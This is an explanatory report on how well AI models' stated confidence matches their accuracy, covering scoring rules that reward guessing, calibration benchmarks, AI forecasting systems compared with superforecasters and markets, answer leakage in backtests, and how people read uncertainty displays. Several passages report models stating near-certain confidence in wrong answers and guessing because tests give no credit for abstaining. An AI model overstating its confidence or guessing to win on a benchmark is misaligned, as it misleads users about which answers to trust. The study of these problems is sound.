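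Asking an instruction-tuned model how confident it is doesn't reliably show whether its answer is right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. It also cites a finding by Miao and Ungar (2026) that models represent information about their accuracy separately from the confidence they state. A model may therefore contain useful information about its accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

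### Why guessing pays on most tests

The tests that developers use to compare models also favour guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score is p points if it answers and zero if it abstains. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever p is above zero, even if the question asks for a person's birthday and a random date has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

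Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating the threshold t in the question. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.5, a wrong answer costs one point, and with t at 0.9 it costs nine. (For t at 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, graded by another language model, could give partial credit, but its grading instructions suggested that "I don't know" might score below a passable answer containing false statements.

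The effect on rankings can be large. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper for general readers, compares two of the company's models on a set of hard factual questions called SimpleQA. The last three rows follow from its figures:

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, among the questions it answered | 46% | 24% |
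| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Points per 100 questions, one point off per error | −4 | −51 |

The older model, o4-mini, ranks higher only if errors carry almost no penalty. A penalty of 0.05 points would reverse the order. Under the proposal, a model would know the penalty beforehand and could abstain more often, so the last row shows only how much the ranking depends on the scoring.

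This argument explains why a model guesses when it could abstain, but not why it would state high confidence in the guess. A model could name a date, add that it is 1% sure and lose no marks on an ordinary test. The preference for confident wording may come from another part of the training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and others (2025), who found that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, often gave higher scores to confident answers whether or not they were right.

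A penalty with one threshold shows only whether a model's confidence is on the correct side of that threshold. Asking the model for a probability and computing the Brier score would test all thresholds at once.

### Higher confidence in its own answers

A chatbot's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six models a question with one of its four possible answers, placed in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a percentage it wrote, and a phrase it chose from a scale from "very low" to "very high".

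On average, confidence was 16, 18 and 27 percentage points higher, respectively, when the answer appeared as the model's own. For the written percentage, the difference ranged from 1.5 points in the larger Llama model to 35 points in the larger Qwen model.

The researchers suggest presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, then asking for the confidence. This reduced the ECE by between 0.10 and 0.26 on average, depending on the measure, and required no retraining. However, the models rated all four possible answers to each question, three of which were wrong. On such a test, anything that lowered all of an overconfident model's ratings would have improved its calibration, so the result doesn't show that the remedy makes the models better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

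Kim and Kang found reason to doubt that a model's stated confidence reliably separates correct answers from wrong ones. They gave models either the correct answer or a plausible wrong answer that another model had produced, without saying where it came from. Stated confidence barely differed between correct and wrong answers, and it was relatively high for wrong answers that the model had itself given before.

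### Eleven models and a test with known odds

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions and registered their main analyses in advance. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their favoured answers, and 79% of those answers were right.

This average combines cases of overconfidence and underconfidence. On logic problems from a law school entrance test, the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right 34% of the time with an average confidence of 89%. On reading questions from a college entrance test, OpenAI's o3 was right 98% of the time with an average confidence of 76%. People also tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder.

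Different sets of questions vary in subject as well as difficulty, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of difficulty. Michael and colleagues therefore wrote a set called LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. A typical question is at what age an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die. The model gives an age and its confidence that that age is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

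The true chance can be calculated from official US life tables. For a guess of k and a margin of r years, it is

Σ (chance of surviving to age i) × (chance of dying at age i, having reached it)

where i runs from k − r to k + r, and the chance of surviving takes into account the age the person has already reached. This gives the exact chance for each answer, so the test doesn't need thousands of people's actual deaths.

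For the narrowest margin, the models stated an average confidence of 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. For the widest, they stated 80.5%, and the true chance was 92.0%. Their confidence rose as the task got easier, but by less than the true chance did.

The study classes five of the models as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six as chat models. On LifeEval the averages were:

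| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True chance that the answer was within the margin | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Increase in overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |
| Correlation between stated confidence and true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidence stated as a multiple of 5% | 61% | 91% |

Both groups guessed the ages almost equally well, and the best possible guesses would have scored 56.8%. The groups differed in how well they judged their chances of being right. A model that always stated the same confidence would become about 10 points more overconfident for every 10-point rise in difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, a chat model from 2024, came very close to this pattern.

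Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables from their training text. The researchers had another model check the written reasoning for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, half of those from o3, and only one of 751 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, another reasoning model. On the answers that showed no sign of the tables, Sonnet 3.7 had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.270 for Claude Haiku 3. Memorization therefore can't explain the whole advantage, though some of the gap may be due to Sonnet 3.7 being newer than Haiku 3.

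The advantage didn't hold on every set of questions. In one set, the models rated ready-made answers, 52% of which were right. Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, gave them an average confidence of 96%. The prompt had told the models that these answers were their own. If Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues are right, that may have raised the ratings.

### Tests of newer models

All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier. A more recent test, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required careful calculation or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

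Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest models. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

These scores measure more than calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time and would have scored 0.143 by always stating 82.7% confidence. It scored better than that, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four types of question.

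Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested models that were current in September 2026. One test was an easy quiz in which they had to read values from pictures of charts and tables:

| Model | Right answers | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% |
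| Grok 4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% |

Four of the six models were underconfident, which is expected on easy questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident by more than 13 points, although it did well on ConfidenceBench.

Sánchez also gave six models the harder task of answering financial questions by searching a folder of documents. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, the share of right answers fell by 4 to 18 percentage points, to between 68% and 81%. He reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. That would be a serious failing, but the evidence is limited. The test had only 41 questions, each asked three times, and a check of the grading program showed that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how the program marked answers. Sánchez works for a company, Toryx, that plans to adapt the test for military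 staff work.

Several models are too cautious on easy questions in these tests, so it is hard to call current models simply overconfident. It is less clear whether their confidence falls far enough on hard questions, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro this seems to depend on the kind of question. The testers already knew the answers to all the questions, which is not the case with forecasts of world events.

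### What developers report

Developers could answer much of this themselves, since they already run their models on dozens of tests. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) looked at the public reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. None gave calibration results, although OpenAI had done so for GPT-4 in 2023.

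The two researchers describe their review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The review doesn't cover any of the models Sánchez tested, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, so it can't show whether the latest reports differ from earlier ones.

OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gave abstention and error rates on SimpleQA. These rates show how often a model guesses wrongly, but not whether its stated confidence is calibrated.

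Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every test result to include a calibration score. Most existing tests already determine whether each answer is right, so developers would only have to record a confidence as well. Calibration is harder to score for essays and other open-ended text, which may be partly right and can be good in many different ways. Developers would also have to specify which signal they had measured. Users of a chatbot see only its text, so well-calibrated token probabilities are of little use to them if the verbalized confidence is wrong. Many companies also restrict access to their models' token probabilities, so outsiders cannot apply corrections such as temperature scaling.

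ChatGPT shows users a general warning that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. The warning is true, but it is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

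## Language models that forecast world events

A language model can't have learned in training whether a central bank will raise its interest rate next month, because nobody knows yet. It has to estimate a probability from what is public today. Researchers compare such estimates with market prices and with the forecasts of superforecasters, people who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study, summarised in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

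### From a question to a probability

In July 2026 the Bank of Korea had to decide whether to hold its base rate at 2.50%. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked language models for the chance of a hold, using only information from before 1 July. A forecasting system is a program that leads a language model through such a question in steps. With invented numbers, they might go as follows:

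1. The system splits the question into smaller ones. How did the bank's committee last vote? What has the governor said since? Is inflation rising?
2. It searches for evidence on each of these, and uses what it finds to choose the next search.
3. It looks for a base rate, such as the share of recent meetings at which the bank left its rate alone. Suppose this is 80%.
4. It adjusts the base rate for the evidence. A split vote, the governor's guidance and faster inflation all point to a rise, so it lowers the chance of a hold to 30%.
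5. It repeats the research from the start several times, and gets 20%, 30% and 40%.
6. It averages the forecasts, which gives 30%, and moves the result further from 50%, to 19%.

The bank raised its rate.

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured what several of these steps contribute. Their system comes from a laboratory of the investment firm Bridgewater and uses OpenAI's model o3. They tested it on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public test of forecasts about world events:

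| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Ten forecasts averaged, no search | 0.123 |
| The same, with three searches planned in advance | 0.117 |
| The same, with each search chosen after seeing the last | 0.114 |
| A supervisor added to settle disagreements | 0.113 |
| Full system, with the move away from 50% | 0.108 |
| Median forecast of superforecasters | 0.111 |

A single run had a Brier score of 0.118, and the average forecast from ten runs scored 0.114. Averaging helps because the Brier score squares the errors. If two runs forecast 20% and 80%, their scores average 0.34 whether or not the event happens, but their average forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

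The way the system combines its runs also affects accuracy. When Alur and colleagues had a language model read all ten forecasts and write a final one, it gave too much weight to outliers and did worse than the plain average. Their supervisor instead looks for points on which the runs disagree, such as the correct base rate, and searches for evidence to settle them. Its revised forecast replaces the average only if the supervisor reports high confidence in the change.

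### Moving forecasts away from 50%

Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge their forecasts. For example, o3 calculated that a swimming record that had stood for 14 years had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for surprises. The researchers suspect that training on human preferences causes the hedging, although such training tends to make models overconfident about facts.

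They correct for it by multiplying the log-odds of every forecast by a constant:

new log-odds = 1.73 × old log-odds

The log-odds of 0.70 are ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.47, the log-odds of 0.81. This calculation uses the formula for correcting a sepsis score, with a = 0 and b = 1.73.

| Before | 5% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After | 0.6% | 19% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 98% |

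Forecasts near 50% hardly move. (The report mentions one that falls from 0.497 to 0.381, but the formula gives 0.495.)

If an event with a forecast of 70% happens, the adjustment cuts the squared error from 0.09 to 0.04. If it doesn't happen, the error rises from 0.49 to 0.66. On a single question, the adjustment therefore helps only if the forecast was on the right side of 50%. Over many questions, it lowers the average squared error, or Brier score, only if events given 70% happen more than about 76% of the time. If they happen exactly 70% of the time, the forecasts were already calibrated, and the adjustment raises the Brier score by 0.013.

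On ForecastBench the forecasts were too cautious, and the adjustment improved the Brier score from 0.114 to 0.108. Alur and colleagues took the constant, the square root of 3, from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting it to the test questions. When they fitted the adjustment to a different set of questions, the score was 0.110, so the best adjustment partly depends on the questions. It probably also depends on the model, since a model whose forecasts are less cautious needs less adjustment.

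The superforecasters' median was also too cautious, and adjusting it with a constant of 1.72 improved it most. The AIA Forecaster still scored slightly better after both were adjusted.

### Likely parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench keeps adding questions about events that have not yet happened. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and half from data series such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that the performance of several systems was no longer statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters. The announcement, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, ranked a system from Cassi AI first. That system generates sub-questions, searches for recent evidence and combines forecasts from several language models.

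The institute tested the assumption that each system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A value of 0.41 means that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally accurate, because a test with too few questions can miss a real difference. By August, only 57 of the market questions that the superforecasters had answered were resolved.

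The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It compares them with newer systems by statistical extrapolation, which it warns becomes less reliable over time. It also warns that the ranking may shift as more questions resolve. Many of the confidence intervals overlap, and the institute considers the results more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI being ahead.

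Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench's human baseline has not been updated since July 2024. The superforecasters in that baseline worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. ForecastBench does not show how AI systems compare with a team of superforecasters working today.

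The old baseline could also overstate how well superforecasters would do today. For market questions, ForecastBench measures each forecaster's accuracy relative to the market price. If prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade in these markets, the same superforecasters would find them harder to beat.

A new round with superforecasters would settle part of this. The institute planned one for autumn 2026, but a news search found no report of its results.

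### Market prices in the prompt

For questions taken from markets, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. Good Judgment objects that a system may just copy that price. The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for example, correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post, worked out how well copying would do. ForecastBench publishes a Brier Index:

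Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. ForecastBench also adjusts the Brier score for the difficulty of the questions. On market questions in August 2026, the results were:

| | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
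| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

ForecastBench's own models would have scored better by copying the market price exactly. Cassi's system scored better than it would have by copying the price, so copying alone can't explain its score. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some mentioned using them.

Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The comparison is strict because the price on the due date was newer than the one the forecasters had seen.

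Alur and colleagues separated the effect of the price from that of search. On 76 market questions from ForecastBench, their system had these Brier scores:

| | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Without the market price | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| With the market price | 0.103 | 0.075 |

The price alone scored 0.096, so the system's research added information that the price lacked. The price was harder to beat on 322 questions from more heavily traded markets, where it scored 0.111 and the system scored 0.126. A weighted average of the two, with about one third of the weight on the system and two thirds on the price, scored 0.106, better than either alone. A system that is less accurate than the market can therefore still be useful to someone who also looks at the price.

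### What a tournament rank can prove

On 5 September 2026, AI systems finished first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times, it was the first time an AI system had won.

How much this proves depends on how many of the entrants were AI systems. If the AI and human entrants were equally skilled, AI systems would take at least three of the top five places only about 1% of the time if they made up a tenth of the entrants, and about 21% of the time if they made up a third.

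A rank also doesn't show whether the winner's probabilities were calibrated. A forecaster who cares only about finishing first has a reason to exaggerate their probabilities, because a bold forecaster who gets lucky can overtake a calibrated one. The Cup weakens this incentive by dividing its prize money in proportion to points. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares recent tournament successes to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head contests. Its author works with Preseen, a company that enters such tournaments, so this caution goes against his interest.

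Stories of trading profits are even weaker evidence. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. People are much more likely to hear about such a trader than about those who lost money with similar systems.

Metaculus also compares professional forecasters and AI systems more directly, by having them answer the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is no evidence of a real difference (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still ranked above every individual AI system, although an AI system won the Cup that summer.

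### How tests on past events leak answers

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so researchers also ask about past events and have the system forecast as if it were an earlier date. This measures forecasting only if nothing published after that date reaches the system.

A language model asked to forecast a past event may have read about the outcome in training. Researchers can avoid this by choosing events that happened after the model's training data ends, but the same test won't work for newer models trained on data that covers those events.

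Search can also reveal the answer, even when the researcher sets a date limit, because old web pages change. Alur and colleagues searched for information about a company's shares as of July 2024 and got a price from July 2025, taken from a live display on the page. A search for a chess player's rating returned a Wikipedia article that described his later results.

An estimated 1.65% of the forecasting system's search results leaked information from after the forecast date. Removing every forecast flagged by the leak detector changed the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, so leakage can't explain much of the system's accuracy. With a different model, OpenAI's OSS-120b, 17% of searches leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. That model scored 0.108 on the heavily traded markets and would have seemed to beat the market price if nobody had checked for leaks.

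The choice of questions can also give away answers. Wang and colleagues describe a test called Hindcast that keeps only markets where earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won, so the available evidence tends to point to the right answer. Another test, Agentic Time Machine, filters web pages with a program that is given the answer. The program withheld a genuine forecast of an award nomination because the forecast turned out to be correct.

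### FABench's 287 questions

Wang and colleagues built FABench to avoid these problems. It has 287 yes-or-no questions, all posed as of 1 July 2026, on subjects from finance to sport. Half of the deadlines fell within about two months. The models could search the live web and an archive of 20 million news pages saved before that July date. A separate language model screened the web pages by date without seeing the question, and withheld 16% of them. In a second, more careful review of 3,087 pages, only 14 that had passed the screen appeared to contain information from after 1 July.

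Some risk of leakage remains in the questions. Language models wrote most of them and had access to the outcome when writing some. This may have influenced the content of those questions.

Eight models forecast each question once in each setting. The table gives the Brier Index, without a correction for difficulty:

| Model | No search | Archive only | Archive and web | Pages read per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
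| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.5 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.2 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 51.8 | 0.6 |

The answer was yes for 62% of the questions, so someone who knew this and always forecast 62% would score 51.5. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 58.4, which is not far above that. Its score corresponds to a Brier score of 0.173, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 50%.

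Search improved every model, by 3.4 points on average. The archive alone provided about four fifths of that gain, and it can't contain later news, so leakage explains little of it. Models that read more pages tended to gain more. Kimi K3 read almost seven pages per question and gained 5.8 points, while Claude Opus 5.5 read less than one and gained 2.4. But there were only eight models, and they also differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that Opus would gain as much if it read more.

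The benefit varied by subject. With search, the models averaged 63.2 on health but 49.8 on 13 weather questions, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time.

For 54 questions, Wang and colleagues could compare the models' forecasts with prices on the prediction market Polymarket from just before 1 July. Without search, every model was 1.8 to 10.8 points less accurate than the market. With search, six of the eight models scored between 1.8 points below the market and 2.7 points above it, with the best three slightly ahead.

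This result is weaker than it sounds, because 54 questions are too few to establish such small differences and many of the markets were thinly traded. Among the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket, the median market had only about $10,400 in trades over its lifetime. A price that few people have bet on is easier to match than the prices that were more accurate than the AIA Forecaster. Of the other 21 questions, 19 had slightly different rules from the matching market contract.

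GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, but their expected calibration errors (ECE) were 0.058 and 0.110. With 287 forecasts in ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. The test therefore shows no clear fault in Astra's calibration, whereas chance can't easily explain Opus's average gap of 11 percentage points. A gap that size adds at least 0.012 to a Brier score, and the two models' scores differ by only 0.008. Recalibration might let Opus catch up, but the ECE doesn't show whether its forecasts were too extreme or too cautious.

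### Where the models went wrong

On 76 questions, about a quarter of the total, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, both with and without search. On 28 of these, no model beat the constant forecast.

That count alone isn't evidence of poor forecasting. A forecast scores worse than a forecast of 50% whenever it favors the wrong outcome, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 70% does that 30% of the time. To find actual mistakes, Wang and colleagues traced the models' research on eight questions.

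Search helped when decisive evidence was already public. On the Bank of Korea question, the models put the chance of a hold at 60% to 83% without search, because the bank had not changed its rate for a long time. Search turned up the split vote and the governor's guidance, and no model then put the chance above 30%. Search corrected the average forecast in this way on 41 questions and misled the models on 11.

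One of the 11 questions on which models were misled was about an uncrewed Indian space mission. With only web search, four models put the chance of a launch by 15 September at 50% to 75%. Two of them gave more weight to a launch window from social media than to a newer statement by the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of the year or later. The mission did not launch by 15 September. Most of the 11 questions were about finance, so this case may not be typical.

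Sometimes the published evidence itself was wrong. The models gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's new *Moana* film would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend, in line with industry forecasts. The film took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. Further searching by the models would mostly have found the same forecasts.

In another case, the models relied on correct evidence about the wrong coin. Asked whether the US Mint would release a coin showing Donald Trump by mid-September, they found that a gold coin takes months to produce and gave a chance of 35% or less. They overlooked a $1 coin, which the Mint released on a faster schedule.

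### Long-range, rare and conditional questions

Most of this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months away, but users can also ask about 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by then. Within five minutes it gave a 7% chance, on the grounds that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that 50 years of work on vaccines had failed. The reasoning is sensible, but nobody can check the forecast for 14 years, and even then a single outcome will be little evidence of whether 7% was right.

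Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, mentions only one study of forecasts over 25 years, and the forecasters in that study were human.

Testing forecasts of rare events takes many more cases. If a system correctly gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, about three should happen. But six or more would happen by luck about 8% of the time, so six events wouldn't clearly show that the true rate was 2%. None of the results above measures rare events separately.

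The Brier score also barely penalizes errors in low probabilities. If an event has a true chance of 5%, and a system estimates this correctly but then multiplies the log-odds by 1.73, its forecast falls to 0.6%, while its expected Brier score gets worse by only 0.002. A town using that forecast to decide whether to prepare for a flood would think the flood was about one-eighth as likely as it really is. An adjustment that improves the average score can therefore do the most harm to people who have to plan for unlikely disasters.

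Human and AI forecasters both seem to find progress in AI hard to predict. Astral Codex Ten reports that the top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. One such miss proves little, and although repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying, they aren't independent, because an error about the general pace of AI affects every forecast about it.

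A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as a recession if a certain party wins an election. The institute tested AI systems on such questions around 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Its researchers expected gradual improvement. In November 2026 they were preparing a new test and still thought the systems were behind top superforecasters.

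Conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a recession if the opposition wins an election, are slow to check because they can be scored only when the condition comes true. If each condition has a 20% chance, only about 20 of 100 forecasts can be scored. Even a calibrated forecast may not tell a voter whether the opposition's policies would cause a recession. A weak economy can cause a government to lose an election and then continue under the winner, so a recession may be more likely after the opposition wins even if its policies do no harm.

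The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test causal forecasts. Unlike an election, a saved game can be reloaded, so researchers can change one decision and play on many times to see how often the outcome changes.

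## Experiments on how people read a machine's uncertainty

FutureSearch's system estimated a 7% chance that respiratory infections would halve by 2040. It could instead have given "very unlikely", a range or no answer. The form matters because people act on what they understand, and a calibrated number doesn't help someone who misreads it, as many people misread a 30% chance of rain.

### Bus times as dots

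Phone apps usually predict a single arrival time for a bus. A rider who reads "5 minutes" may stop for a coffee and miss a bus that arrives in two. Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016), in *When (ish) is My Bus?*, surveyed 172 users of one such app, OneBusAway. These riders most wanted to know how likely the displayed status was to be right and how likely the predicted time was to change, and they couldn't easily find out either.

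The researchers designed a display called a quantile dotplot. It divides the bus's possible arrival times into, for example, 20 equally likely slices and puts one dot on a timeline for each, so every dot stands for a 5% chance. Unlike a fixed 90% range, it lets riders choose their own risk of missing the bus. If the first two dots are at 6 and 7 minutes, a rider who is willing to miss the bus 2 times in 20 can count two dots from the left and reach the stop just after the 7-minute mark, as Vega's *Quantile Dot Plot Example* explains. Someone on the way to a job interview might accept only a 1-in-20 chance of missing it, and so arrive just after the 6-minute mark.

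When people estimated probabilities from a display with few dots, their estimates had about 1.15 times less variance than with a density plot, a smooth curve in which area stands for probability. This made the estimates 1 to 3 percentage points more precise. *Subtleties of discretized density plots*, a blog post by one of Kay's collaborators, explains that with dots people don't have to judge areas, which they do badly.

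People who read probabilities slightly more accurately may not make better decisions. Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, therefore paid people according to the results of their choices. Participants saw predictions in a modified version of OneBusAway and decided when to catch a bus. A computer then drew the arrival time at random from the forecast distribution and showed them the result. They could earn more by waiting less at the stop.

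With 50 dots, people's choices were worth on average 97% as much as the best possible strategy, 5 percentage points more than with a single predicted time (95% confidence interval 2 to 8 points). Each person's choices were also more consistent. A curve showing the chance that the bus will have come by each minute did almost as well, although earlier researchers had thought it too hard for the public. Density plots, ranges and text did about 1 to 5 points worse than the best displays.

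The results for text depended on which probability it gave. "An 80% chance of arriving in 5 minutes or later" suits a rider who accepts a 20% risk of missing the bus, but a more cautious rider can't work out from it when to leave.

Participants also improved with practice. With the best displays, decision quality rose by about 5 points during the study, as participants saw how their earlier choices had turned out. Someone who looks up a house price once in ten years gets no such practice, so these results may not apply to them.

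### Percentages, counts and ranges

A probability can be more useful than advice. Kay and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people decided whether to salt roads before a cold night. Salting cost money, and so did failing to salt when it was needed. People who saw a probability along with the temperature forecast made better decisions than people who saw only the forecast. They also did better than people who were told which choice was best on average. Kay and colleagues think this is because the best choice often means salting roads that don't freeze. After a few such nights, people may stop trusting the advice, while people who see a probability already know that the salt may turn out to be unnecessary.

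Percentages are harder to use when people have to combine several of them. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test gives a positive result for 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. Many people guess far too high when asked how likely a patient with a positive result is to have the disease. The same facts are easier to use as counts. Of 1,000 patients, 10 have the disease, and 8 of those test positive, as do 99 of the 990 healthy patients. So 8 of the 107 patients who test positive, or about 7%, have the disease.

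Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave problems of this kind to 48 doctors in 1998. The doctors reasoned correctly in 46% of cases when the information was given as counts and in 10% when it was given as percentages. The effect is large, but the doctors had to combine the probabilities themselves, so the study doesn't show that "20 out of 100" is easier to understand than "20%" when a program has already done the calculation.

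Designers sometimes leave out a range for fear that it will make people distrust the estimate. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some participants read a figure, such as one about immigration, with a numerical range, and others read a statement in words that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words.

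The experiments used published facts, not a machine's forecasts, and measured trust without testing how people make decisions. Still, they give a company such as Zillow little reason to hide the range around an estimate. They don't show whether readers know how often the true value should fall inside that range, and Zillow doesn't tell them.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

In 1951 a US intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording.

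Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, studied how people in 24 countries read the probability words in reports by the UN's climate panel. The panel defines "very likely", for example, as a chance above 90%, but readers took its terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than it intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their readings closer to the panel's definitions. Fernandes and colleagues add that the meaning of such terms can change with context.

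Small differences in wording can affect whether people rely on a language model's answer. *Relying on the Unreliable (2024)* measured how often people did so when a trivia answer followed different phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I am sure it's | 84% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
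| I am certain it's | 96% |

The difference between phrases of doubt and phrases of certainty is very large, but the smaller differences are less reliable. All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that each phrase received only about 25 judgements. With so few, chance would typically shift a figure near 50% by about 10 points, so "fairly sure" may not be stronger than "pretty sure".

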